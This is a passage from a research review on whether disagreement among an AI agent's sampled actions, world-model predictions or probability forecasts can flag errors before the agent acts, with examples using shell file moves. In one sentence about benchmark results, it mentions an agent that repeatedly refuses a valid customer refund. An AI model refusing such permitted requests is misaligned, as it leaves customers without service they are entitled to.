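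The rules are preconditions for actions. If 19 of 20 plausible examples of drawing liquid with an electronic pipette have the power on, the support for that condition is 0.95. The condition becomes a candidate requirement if its support reaches a set threshold and the alternatives are rare enough. The planner can then infer that switching on the pipette must come first.

The weakness is that the same language model both generates the transitions and judges them. If it wrongly predicts that a pipette works without power, it may produce that transition repeatedly and rate it plausible every time. The table would then record the error as a well-supported entry. Karpodinis and Kalles's preliminary evaluation examines whether the method can extract rules and use them to repair a procedure, and isn't designed to test whether split or ambiguous entries are wrong more often than unanimous ones.

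#### Disagreement between programs

A language model can also write a world model as a program, which then predicts next states without further sampling from the language model. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes and revises many such programs, each of which predicts what an action will do in a given state. The disagreement score is the entropy of the programs' predictions divided by its maximum, so a 5–3–2 split among ten programs scores 0.45, as it does under Code-MUE's measure. The system adds the states and actions with the highest scores to the next prompt to indicate which rules are in doubt. The score does not affect which program the system finally selects.

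A high disagreement score may reflect an old mistake that later versions have corrected, because the vote includes every program written so far. Programs revised from the same ancestor may also share a mistake and therefore agree on a wrong prediction.

In a block-stacking task, the system won 60 per cent of episodes, compared with 100 per cent for a version that could learn from hidden states. Six and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the example episodes not settling what the gripper does at the end of a row. When they sent the language model the same request 50 times, it returned an exactly correct program for this task 36 per cent of the time. Comparing how those programs handled the end of a row might have exposed the uncertain rule. However, their main results are rewards and win rates, which don't show whether the transitions the programs disagreed on most were the ones they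 got wrong.

#### Disagreement with a second predictor

In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) compare the next state an agent imagines with the prediction of a small model trained on real transitions. When the two have little in common, the agent revises its prediction or its action. Agents planning this way completed 83.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 76.6 per cent for the next-best way of combining the two kinds of model. The experiments simulated GPT-4o mini's behaviour, including its responses to corrections, so the gain depends on the simulation being realistic.

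Their measure of agreement also misses some disagreements, because it compares which parts of the state the two predictions change but not the new values. If the agent expects a task to become "completed" and the second model expects it to become "failed", they get a perfect agreement score because both predict a change to the same task.

### The closest tests against real errors

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *MLE-World*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 recorded runs of machine-learning programs. The model reads a new program and predicts its terminal output, including any error message and the final validation score. On 1,700 programs kept out of training, a language-model judge found that 77.9 per cent of the model's predicted outputs matched the real ones, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best prompted model.

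The first token of each prediction is the type of error that will stop the program, or a label for no error. Ko and colleagues used the probability of the most likely type as a confidence score. They sorted the held-out programs into five groups by this score and found that every part of the prediction, not only the error type, was right more often in groups with higher scores.

Ko and colleagues' score is a token likelihood, but here it is closely related to an agreement share. Suppose the model gives "no error" a probability of 0.7 and two error types 0.2 and 0.1. If it wrote many predictions at a temperature of 1, about 70 per cent would begin with "no error". With unlimited samples, the agreement share on that field would therefore approach the score. Their result is a good reason to expect agreement on a short, important field to be related to the accuracy of the whole prediction.

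It is less clear how far this extends. Averages over five groups don't give an AUROC. The training and test programs also came from the same 17 tasks. If some tasks are easy and the model is confident about all their programs, the score could separate easy tasks from hard ones without identifying the wrong predictions within a task. A prompted model that has never trained on recorded outcomes may have less informative probabilities.

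Research on robots shows how to check whether disagreement tracks error only because some cases are harder than others. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a model that predicts a robot's motion. Errors varied about threefold between the ten test episodes, so a correlation pooled across episodes could have reflected only which episodes were hard. Disagreement still tracked error with the episode and the number of steps ahead held constant. But the model was not a language model, and the difference between two predicted motions is much easier to measure than the difference between two descriptions of a web page.

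Text games would be a good place to run the missing test on language models. The game engine can restore an earlier state and repeat the action, which shows whether the outcome varies. It can also list the objects that changed, which avoids having to judge whole descriptions.

### Agents that ignore accurate simulations

A reliable warning helps little if the agent doesn't respond to it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that can read images try out actions before taking them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, moving through rooms, handling objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The "world model" for these tasks was a copy of the environment itself, so its predictions were accurate.

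Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average in these tasks when they could use the simulation. Across these tasks and a set of questions about images, some models used simulation in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Models misused about 15 per cent of simulated results, and performance fell by up to 5 per cent in some settings. Llama models asked for simulations most often but gained little from them. Within the GPT series, larger models asked less often than smaller ones. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater confidence in their own reasoning.

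They trace the failures to three steps: deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and using it in the next decision. For example, some agents simulated only one possible future, or kept to their original reasoning after the simulation contradicted it. Sampling ten predictions would give such an agent more results to interpret. A developer who wants disagreement to affect what the agent does may therefore need to build the response into the surrounding software rather than leave it to the agent.

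## Should an agent check its sampled actions or its sampled outcome predictions?

Software that stops an agent when its samples disagree can sample the agent's next action or the predicted outcome of an action. It can fix the history $h$, which is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and draw several next actions from $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$. It can also fix one proposed action $a$ and draw several predictions of what that action will do from the world model $\pi_\theta(o \mid c(s), a)$. Each set of samples has its own agreement share and entropy, and the samples in one set can agree while those in the other disagree.

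Nearly all the evidence concerns actions. The experiments in this section measured agreement among proposed actions, final answers or whole runs of an agent, so their figures apply to outcome predictions only by analogy.

### Four combinations of agreement and disagreement

Suppose a user asks an agent to put away `report.txt`. The agent samples ten actions, then samples ten outcome predictions for each distinct action. The votes in the table are invented.

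| Situation | Proposed actions | Predicted effects | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listing shows that `archive` is a directory | 10 `mv report.txt archive` | All predict a move into it | Act |
| No listing | 5 `mv report.txt archive/`, 5 `mv -t archive report.txt` | All predict that no file is lost | Run either command |
| No listing | 10 `mv report.txt archive` | 5–3–2 | Run `ls -F` |
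| No listing, and the user said "archive the report" | 5 `mv report.txt archive`, 5 `gzip report.txt` | Split for both commands | Ask the user, then check the folder |

In the second row, the slash and the `-t` option both make GNU `mv` require `archive` to be a directory. Both commands move the report there if it is one and stop with an error if it isn't. Comparing the commands' text gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, so a gate on actions would stop the agent even though the choice of command makes no difference.

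The case in the third row is more dangerous. All ten proposals agree, perhaps because `mv report.txt archive` is the usual way to write such a command, but the agent doesn't know what the command will do in this folder. A gate on actions would let the command through. Only a check on the predictions can reveal the risk, and even that can fail, since a world model may make the same wrong prediction ten times.

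An agent's choice between actions can cause harm even when its sampled predictions agree about what each action does. Suppose a listing shows that `archive` is an ordinary file. In five samples the agent proposes `mv report.txt archive`, and in five it adds the option `-n`, which prevents overwriting. The world model correctly predicts every time that the plain command destroys the old contents of `archive` and that the `-n` version changes nothing.

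Entropy can separate this case from the harmless one. Let $p(a)$ be the share of samples that propose action $a$, and let $O$ be the predicted outcome when the action is drawn in those proportions. Then

$$H(O) = \sum_a p(a)\, H(O \mid a) + I(A; O).$$

The sum measures uncertainty about what each action will do, and the mutual information $I(A; O)$ measures how much the outcome depends on which action the agent picks. If the agent cares only about data loss, both terms are zero for the two careful commands in the second row. For the plain command with and without `-n`, the sum is zero and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. The entropy of the actions is 0.69 nats in both cases, so the agent can't use it to tell them apart. The agent has reason to inspect the folder when the sum is large, and to recheck what the user wants when the mutual information is large.

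### Agreement among whole runs

Many studies of action consistency repeat an entire task from the start instead of resampling one step, and the two measurements can differ a good deal. If an agent picks its usual action with probability 0.95 at each of ten steps, it completes its usual sequence only about 60 per cent of the time. After two runs first differ, later actions may also differ because the agent has a different history and is in a different situation.

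In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) repeated whole runs on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or give its final answer. Four models attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, making 8,000 runs. Depending on the model, the ten runs on a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences.

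Models were 82 to 87 per cent accurate on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41 to 65 per cent accurate where they used four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both varied searches and wrong answers. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

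Mehta also tested how well consistency detects a wrong majority answer, and found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.78. These figures are somewhat favourable because they include only the best measure for each model. That measure was the entropy of the final answers for three of the four models and a count of action sequences for Gemini, which scored 0.78. Most of this evidence is therefore about agreement on answers.

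The same is true of a rule Mehta tested for deciding when to answer. The agent runs three times and answers only if all three final answers match, even if the actions that led to them differ.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
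| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting barely helped any model, but withholding answers when the runs disagreed helped three of the four. Mehta argues that a wrong early action, such as a search for the wrong person, puts the rest of the run on a wrong path, so the errors repeat across runs and a vote can't remove them. For Claude, 61 per cent of the wrong majority answers came from questions on which it used at most two action sequences.

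A sampling fault in a hosted model can inflate agreement and make an agent look very confident. Gemini at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99 per cent of runs, because the service did not fully apply the temperature setting until Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

### Agreement at a single step

A gate that acts before a command runs needs a signal for that step. Mehta's data show how often the runs agreed at each step, which allows a partial test of agreement as that signal. Agreement on the second action was close to chance at predicting whether the final majority answer was right (AUROC 0.49 to 0.60).

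In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran a cleaner test by keeping the history fixed and resampling only the next action. They used 50 recorded runs in which GPT-4o mini acted as an airline's customer-service agent. At each of the agent's 647 decision points, they sampled five new actions without carrying them out and compared them with the recorded action. Average agreement over a run predicted whether the run succeeded with an AUROC of at most 0.588.

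That result is only weak evidence against step agreement. Only 12 of the 50 runs succeeded, so the estimate is imprecise, and Bouchard and Chauhan call the test underpowered. The comparison also covered only an action's type or name, not its arguments, so two calls that cancel different bookings would count as agreement. And the test measured whether the whole run succeeded, not whether the action at that step was right. A run can fail because of one bad decision with low agreement among thirteen sound decisions with high agreement, and averaging over all fourteen would hide the low agreement on the bad one.

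TrACE, a method from *Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026), uses agreement between sampled actions to decide how many to sample at each step. It starts with two and, if they match, takes that action. If they differ, it keeps sampling until at least 75 per cent agree or it reaches a limit of four or eight samples, then takes the most common action. With a limit of four, each step uses two or four samples, because three can't reach 75 per cent agreement when the first two differ.

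Sethi tested TrACE with Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on 50 problems from GSM8K and on 30 tasks in MiniHouse, a simulated house where the agent fetches an object and puts it somewhere. TrACE matched the accuracy of voting over a fixed number of samples with 33 to 65 per cent fewer model calls. But voting brought no benefit on MiniHouse, where the agent succeeded in 36.7 per cent of episodes under every method, including greedy decoding with one call per step. Greedy decoding used 5.87 calls per task there, against 15.07 for TrACE with a limit of four calls per step.

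Steps with high agreement appeared more often in MiniHouse episodes that succeeded. This is useful evidence that agreement and success are correlated, but the comparison labels every step by its episode's outcome. A correct first move with high agreement therefore counts against agreement if the episode fails, and a mistake with high agreement counts in its favour if the agent recovers and succeeds.

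### Which differences between actions matter?

Some differences between actions are harmless even when the commands can affect the world. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 runs with simulated tools. The models mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the arguments they gave those tools averaged only 0.69.

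Disagreement about the tools was a better warning of error than disagreement about the arguments. When the tool sequences had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2 per cent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 per cent when they were less alike. Argument consistency had a correlation of only 0.12 with correctness, which was not statistically significant. Many of the differences in arguments were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. Vague requests also lowered argument consistency, from 0.72 to 0.52, so disagreement about arguments may reflect ambiguity in the request.

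This result doesn't justify ignoring a command's arguments when an agent works in a shell. For `mv`, the arguments determine which file moves and what it may overwrite. Yagubyan's marking scheme also checked the main arguments against patterns, so a variation that fitted the pattern counted as correct. A safer conclusion is that a gate needs to compare the effects of two commands before treating a difference between them as a warning.

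Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, deal with another source of false disagreement, which is comparing actions taken in different situations. Their method, also called GraphACM, runs an agent ten times on a task and merges equivalent states from different runs into one node of a graph. The state includes relevant history, such as which product pages the agent has already opened. If $n_v$ runs visit node $v$, the method computes $S_v$, the fraction of pairs of those runs that take the same action there. It then combines the nodes into a single score,

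$$S_G = \frac{\sum_v n_v S_v}{\sum_i T_i},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of actions in run $i$. A node that only one run visits has $S_v = 0$.

One of their cases resembles the two careful `mv` commands. The task was to put a saltshaker on a cabinet in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, and all ten runs succeeded. Five began by looking around and five went straight to the first countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 agreed on that first action, so $S_v$ was 0.44. All ten runs later reached the second countertop and took identical actions from there. A gate that required agreement on the first step would have stopped the agent even though it succeeded with either first action.

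GraphACM averaged an AUROC of 0.811 across three models and three environments when predicting whether an agent would succeed in at least half of its runs. The best of the other action-consistency measures averaged 0.729. Dropping the actions' arguments from the comparison lowered GraphACM's average only slightly, to 0.794. But for GPT-5.4 mini in ALFWorld, it lowered the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.807, because "go to" actions with different destinations were then treated as the same.

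The result is better than the near-chance figures for single steps, but it doesn't isolate disagreement about actions. When runs scatter into different states, many nodes are visited by only one run and score zero, so the measure also depends on where the actions led. In ALFWorld, runs on failed tasks averaged 46 to 48 steps, close to the limit of 50, while those on successful tasks averaged 15 to 23. An agent that wanders for 50 steps will visit many states that no other run reaches. The measure also performed worse in WebShop, a simulated shop, with AUROCs of 0.636 to 0.718. WebShop tasks follow a fixed routine of searching, clicking, choosing options and buying, so an agent can buy the wrong product in much the same way every time.

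Disagreement that fades and disagreement that persists can also receive different weights. Recursive Semantic Divergence, a measure from Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compares the actions in two runs by meaning. A pair scores 0 if each action entails the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The measure is the expected value of

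$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a'_t),$$

where $d$ is that score at turn $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later turns less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a contradiction on the first turn alone adds up to 1, and one that continues for three turns adds up to 2.71. The total still describes what the agent does, though, and two contradictory actions may leave the files in the same condition. Abichandani and colleagues themselves point out that an agent can fail as consistently as it succeeds.

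### Comparing where the runs end

Another approach is to compare the results of the runs and ignore the actions that led to them. Bouchard and Chauhan did this alongside several measures of action agreement, in a larger experiment with five models. They used 478 tasks from BFCL-v4, which tests calls to software tools, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. For each task they recorded one greedy run and three more sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and tested whether agreement with the sampled runs predicted whether the greedy run succeeded.

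Judged equivalence used a separate language model to classify whether two complete runs had produced the same net result, regardless of the questions put to the customer or the order of tool calls. The researchers checked its labels against the final state of the database on 1,365 pairs. The model was correct for 88 per cent of the pairs it labelled equivalent, and it identified 93 per cent of the pairs that were equivalent.

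Neither approach was clearly better. The best of four action measures for each combination of model and dataset had an average AUROC of 0.705, while judged equivalence, the only measure of results, averaged 0.686. Choosing the best action measure each time tilts this comparison in favour of actions. Judged equivalence reached 0.868 with Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks. It fell to 0.342 with GPT-4o mini on the telecoms tasks, which means failed runs tended to get higher scores than successful ones. The model succeeded only 11 per cent of the time on those tasks.

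The average similarity of pairs of runs on τ²-bench helps explain both results.

| Pair of runs | Similarity of action sequences | Share judged to have the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| One succeeds, one fails | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Both fail | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Comparing results separates successful pairs of runs from the rest much more clearly than comparing actions does. This is partly by definition, since two runs that pass the same success test will usually have changed the database in the same way. Failed runs can go wrong in many ways, but 40 per cent of the failed pairs still had matching results.

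The researchers also grouped the tasks by whether a model solved them in all four runs, in some or in none. Pairs of runs had the same judged result 96 per cent of the time for tasks that a model always solved, and 40 per cent of the time for both the tasks it sometimes solved and the tasks it never solved. Agreement on results therefore identified the tasks that a model always solved, but did not separate those it sometimes solved from those it never solved. The tasks it never solved also had an average action similarity of 0.50, so an agent that repeatedly refuses a valid refund can look moderately consistent by either measure.

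These findings came from completed runs. They are evidence that results are worth comparing, but a judge that reads completed runs can't stop the first run from deleting a file. To compare results before acting, an agent would need either a disposable copy of the environment or predicted results, which are subject to the world model's errors.

### A good warning may not lead to a better action

Even an accurate warning improves nothing unless the agent has a better action to take. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, writes the change in accuracy from a gate that replaces some actions or answers as

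$$\Delta = P(\text{gate fires})\,\big[e\,r - (1 - e)\,h\big].$$

Here $e$ is the share of stopped proposals that were wrong, $r$ is the share of those wrong proposals that the replacement corrects, and $h$ is the share of stopped correct proposals that the replacement makes wrong. The AUROC helps determine $e$ but gives no information about $r$ or $h$.

The clearest example comes from MiniHouse with the same small Qwen model. One controller prompted the model for the next action using three rewordings of the prompt and replaced the original proposal if fewer than half of the replies matched it. Its agreement score separated successful from failed episodes with an AUROC of 0.990, but the agent succeeded on the same 11 of 30 tasks as with greedy decoding. In a longer version with three repetitions, the controller used 4.32 times as many calls and changed none of the 90 results.

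A larger experiment used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to compare seven methods on 60 GSM8K problems and 60 MiniHouse tasks, for a total of 840 episodes. Three of the methods could replace an answer when agreement was low. None of them replaced any of the 60 GSM8K answers, so the comparison on GSM8K didn't test whether replacement helps. It also had too few errors to show a significant improvement. Greedy decoding made only four, and correcting all of them without adding any would have given a p-value of 0.125, because a paired test needs at least six changes in the same direction to reach significance at the 5 per cent level.

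TrACE did better in the same experiment's second trial, on MiniHouse. Greedy decoding solved 52 of the 60 tasks, and TrACE solved those 52 and four more, with 2.23 times as many calls. But four changes are again too few to be significant in the paired test, and part of the difference may be noise, because the service didn't always return the same output for the same prompt at a temperature of zero.

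Under the formula, how much a warning helps an agent depends on what the agent does next. Suppose a gate stops 20 of 100 shell commands, and 12 of those 20 are wrong. If the agent samples replacement commands, it corrects 3 of the 12 and spoils 1 of the other 8, a net gain of 2. If it runs `ls -F` before choosing again, it corrects 9 and spoils none, a net gain of 9. The gate and its AUROC are the same in both cases, but the listing can supply a missing fact, while new samples come from the same model with the same information.

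A practical advantage of sampling predictions is that an agent can use their disagreement to decide what to check. If the predictions split 5–3–2 over a directory, a new name and an ordinary file, the agent can see which fact is missing and which check would find it, which it couldn't learn from a 5–5 split between two commands.

### A judge's score is not disagreement

Some web agents already use predicted outcomes to accept, reject or correct an action. When a second model scores the predicted page, a low score means that the page looks bad for the task, not that repeated predictions would differ.

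For example, a judge might give 0.9 to a prediction that the report ends up inside `archive`, 0.6 to one that it gets a new name and 0.1 to one that it overwrites another file. With the 5–3–2 vote, the average score is 0.65. An agent that samples only one prediction has a 50% chance of getting the move, which scores 0.9, and would then see no sign of the overwrite. If all ten predictions are of an overwrite, there is no disagreement and the average score is 0.1. The agent then needs a different command, and looking at the folder again won't help.

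In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, predicted outcomes improved the choice between actions that GPT-4o proposed. The ranking used the predictions' content, not how much they varied, so the gain isn't evidence about disagreement.

### Do predictions and choices move together?

Checking only a model's sampled actions may not reveal its doubts about their effects if the model doesn't always act on its own predictions. For example, a model may predict in all ten samples that a command will overwrite a file, and still propose the command in all ten samples when asked to choose an action, because that prompt never led it to consider the effect.

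In Qian and colleagues' experiments with accurate simulators, some agents kept to their original reasoning after a simulation had contradicted it. This gives some reason to expect that a model's choices won't always follow its own predictions, but the experiments didn't measure this because the simulations came from outside the model.

A developer can test whether a model's proposed actions reflect its outcome predictions by changing one fact in the prompt and sampling both. For example, the directory listing in the first prompt could show `archive` as a directory, and the listing in the second could show it as an ordinary file. Suppose all ten predictions change from a move to an overwrite, but the proposed commands change only from ten plain `mv` commands to nine plain ones and one with `-n`, which prevents overwriting. The change in the listing has then affected the model's predictions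 but hardly affected its choice of action. Action agreement is still 0.9, so a gate that relied on it would approve the plain `mv` command even though all ten predictions were that a file would be overwritten.

Outcome disagreement would not stop this command either, because all the predictions agree, so the gate also has to read what they predict.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of the studies discussed here compares disagreement among proposed actions with disagreement among predicted outcomes at the same decision points. Bouchard and Chauhan come closest, but they use the results of finished runs rather than predictions.

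Agreement among sampled actions ought to indicate whether the proposed action is right, and agreement among sampled outcome predictions ought to indicate whether the prediction is right. But a world model can correctly predict the harmful overwrite that a bad command would cause, and it can predict the wrong file name for a good command. A fair comparison therefore could not test each signal only against its own kind of error, because that would not show which one makes a better gate.

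Researchers could compare the two signals by how well each predicts whether the next action will cause a loss that the user didn't ask for. At each step, they would sample ten actions and ten outcome predictions for the most common action, then run that action in a copy of the folder and record any damage. This would give an AUROC for each signal on the same events and show whether using both catches losses that either one alone misses. The test should include folders where the usual command is harmful, because the ten sampled actions are most likely to agree on a mistake there.

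Until such results exist, the choice depends on what the check is meant to prevent. Agreement among repeated runs is the better-supported sign that an agent will complete a task, and it suits work that the agent can safely repeat. Before running a command it can't undo, the agent has more reason to sample predictions of the command's effect, because it may choose the same command every time only out of habit.

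## Does the spread of forecasts about real events show which ones will miss?

An agent about to buy a non-refundable plane ticket may ask a language model how likely a strike is to cancel the flight. The answer is an event forecast and not, strictly, an outcome prediction, because buying the ticket has no effect on the strike, but the agent's choice depends on it in much the same way. A sampled prediction about `mv` gives a single outcome, while a sampled event forecast is usually already a probability. Ten sampled forecasts can therefore agree perfectly on 50 per cent, which is the most uncertain answer possible to a yes-or-no question.

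Scores that group answers by meaning don't suit numerical forecasts. Forecasts of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 would form three groups, with an entropy of 1.10 nats, while 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95 would form two, with an entropy of 0.64. The standard deviation is a better measure because it reflects how far apart the numbers are. An agent could instead ask for a plain yes or no and treat the share of yes votes as a probability, but a model that finds yes only slightly more likely may say yes every time.

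Even the standard deviation captures only part of the uncertainty. If $M$ forecasts $p_m$ have an average of $\bar{p}$, then

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (p_m-\bar{p})^2.$$

The left side is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability $\bar{p}$. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within the individual forecasts, and the second is the variance between them. The sets of forecasts below all average 0.5, so they have the same total, but they divide it differently between the two terms.

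| Ten forecasts | Uncertainty within forecasts | Variance between forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Five of 0.3, five of 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Five of 0, five of 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule based only on spread would let the agent act on the first set, even though every forecast in it is 50%.

### What averaging gains

The Brier score averages $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) used a harder baseline for questions from Polymarket, which always forecasts the overall frequency of yes. It scored 0.216 on their more recent questions, and four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The baseline's forecast never changes, so its spread is zero on every question, including those it gets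 badly wrong.

Spread does have an exact relation to the Brier score, though it is not the one a gate needs. Write each error as $p_m - y = (\bar{p} - y) + (p_m - \bar{p})$, square it and average over the forecasts. The cross terms cancel, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (p_m-y)^2 = (\bar{p}-y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (p_m-\bar{p})^2.$$

The average Brier score of the individual forecasts equals the score of their mean plus their variance. Suppose a model gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for an event that doesn't happen. The individual scores are 0.36, 0.49 and 0.64, which average 0.497. The mean forecast of 0.7 scores 0.490, and the variance is the remaining 0.007.

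If the event does happen, the average score is 0.097 and the mean forecast scores 0.090. The variance is still 0.007, whether the forecast was good or bad. It measures how much an agent gains on average by using the mean instead of one forecast picked at random, not how wrong the mean is. Spread could still be larger on questions where the mean is further off, but the identity doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have to test it on resolved events.

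### A test from weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have long had to check whether spread is informative. They run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same place and time that start from slightly different inputs. The spread-error ratio compares the typical spread of an ensemble with the typical error of its mean:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sqrt{\text{average variance within the ensembles}}}{\sqrt{\text{average squared error of the ensemble means}}}.$$

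A reliable ensemble has a spread-to-error ratio of 1, apart from a small correction for the number of members. If the members typically differ from their mean by 1 degree but the mean typically misses by 2, the ratio is 0.5 and the spread is too narrow. An ensemble can have a ratio of 1 even if its spread is no larger on the days with the biggest errors, so forecasters also sort the days by spread and compare the errors in each group.

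Developers can train a weather model to produce a suitable spread. Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026), in *STIPP*, did so for temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation at 122 weather stations in the French Alps. Their model creates different ensemble members from random noise. One version learns by minimising the following loss at each time step, where $x^i$ are the members and $y$ is the observation:

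$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} |x^i-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i,j} |x^i-x^j|.$$

The first term is the members' average miss, and the second lowers the loss when their forecasts differ. If three members all predict 6 degrees and the temperature reaches 10, the loss is 4. If they predict 4, 6 and 8 instead, the average miss is still 4 but the loss is 2.67. Over many days, the model learns to spread its forecasts where the weather is hard to predict. The spread of ordinary samples from a language model isn't tied to error in this way, since it also depends on the sampling temperature.

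The ratio needs adapting for probabilities. A perfect forecaster that always gives 0.7 to events that happen 70 per cent of the time has no spread, but its typical error is 0.46, because each event either happens or doesn't. To remove the effect of chance, let $q$ be the frequency with which events happen among questions that share an average forecast $\bar{p}$. Their average Brier score is

$$q(1-q) + (\bar{p}-q)^2.$$

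The first term is chance, and only the second reflects poor calibration. The second term is also the group's contribution to reliability in the Murphy decomposition, which Li and colleagues use to break down Brier scores. A useful spread would be wide where $\bar{p}$ is far from $q$. If, among forecasts averaging 0.7, the low-spread events happen 69 per cent of the time and the high-spread ones 50 per cent, then spread has picked out a group whose forecasts are 20 points too high.

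A test of whether spread predicts error has to compare forecasts with similar averages. A well-calibrated forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, and one of 0.05 has an expected score of about 0.05. Forecasts near 0 or 1 also have less room to vary. Spread and error can therefore rise together over a whole set of questions merely because both are larger near 0.5, and the agent could see how close a forecast is to 0.5 without sampling more than once.

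Such a test also needs many questions. With 50 questions whose forecasts average 0.7, split evenly into high and low spread, the difference between how often the events happen in the two groups has a standard error of about 13 points. Only a gap of roughly 25 points or more would stand out from chance.

### Forecasts that barely change between runs

Current systems produce forecasts with little spread to test. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, in which a language-model agent searches the web and builds a forecast in steps. The agent first derives a base probability, from a quantitative model if one fits the question. It then multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence that the base probability leaves out.

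One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The agent calculated a base probability of 0.236, or odds of 0.308, from the latest price and its recent volatility. It multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak overnight futures, 0.78 for the shares' repeated failure to hold above $300, and 1.12 for strong earnings. This gave final odds of 0.229, or a probability of 0.19. The shares did not close above $300.

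Cao and colleagues ran the whole process five times on each of 50 Polymarket events. The standard deviation of the final probability averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini. For 94 to 96 per cent of the events, the standard deviation was below 0.10, so a gate set at 0.10 would have stopped the agent on only two or three events. They present this stability as evidence that the forecasts are reproducible, but don't compare the spread with the forecasts' errors.

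A standard deviation of 0.041 means a variance of about 0.002, so by the variance identity, averaging many runs would improve the Brier score by roughly 0.002. The system scored 0.1225 with GPT-5.4 on a larger set of 562 Polymarket questions, and nearly all of that score comes from chance or from error that the runs share.

Runs can also agree on the final number but disagree about the evidence. When several GPT-5.4 runs cited the same factor in different words, they agreed on whether it raised or lowered the odds in 86 per cent of cases. In the rest, at least one run treated the factor as having the opposite effect, though this usually made little difference to the final forecast. An agent could compare the factors as well as the final forecasts.

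Some errors are likely to affect every run. After a set of stock questions resolved, a language model judged 73 per cent of the factors' directions to be correct and found many more overstated effects than understated ones. If the forecasting model overstates the effect of the same kind of news in every run, the forecast is biased but its spread stays narrow, as with a self-consistent error in question answering.

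The topic of a question indicated more clearly than spread did which forecasts would miss. With GPT-5.4, the Brier score on Polymarket was 0.095 for stocks, 0.126 for cryptocurrencies and 0.252 for sports, where the system did no better than always forecasting 50 per cent. An agent could be more cautious about sports without drawing extra samples, so measuring spread is worth the computation only if it improves on that rule.

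Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, found similar stability on a related task. They had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They ran the prompt three times for each of 6,075 real survey responses. Differences between cases accounted for about 96 per cent of the variance in the model's ratings, and differences between repeated calls accounted for the other 4 per cent. Given the overall variation in the ratings, that 4 per cent implies a standard deviation of about 3 points across repeated calls.

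The model was predicting what a person would say, not an event. A high share of variance between cases doesn't show that its answers were right. Its ratings averaged 56.6, while the real officers' averaged 60.1, and repeating the question would not reveal that gap.

Their results also suggest that a lack of information can make predictions more alike. Within each quarter, the model's ratings varied across officers 90 per cent as much as the real ratings when the prompt included the officer's earlier answers, but only 26 per cent as much for first-time respondents. These figures measure variation between people, not between repeated samples, but they show that the model tended to give a typical answer rather than a wide range when the prompt had the least information about a person. An agent that asks about an unfamiliar airline might likewise get ten similar forecasts based on airlines in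 general.

### When different models disagree

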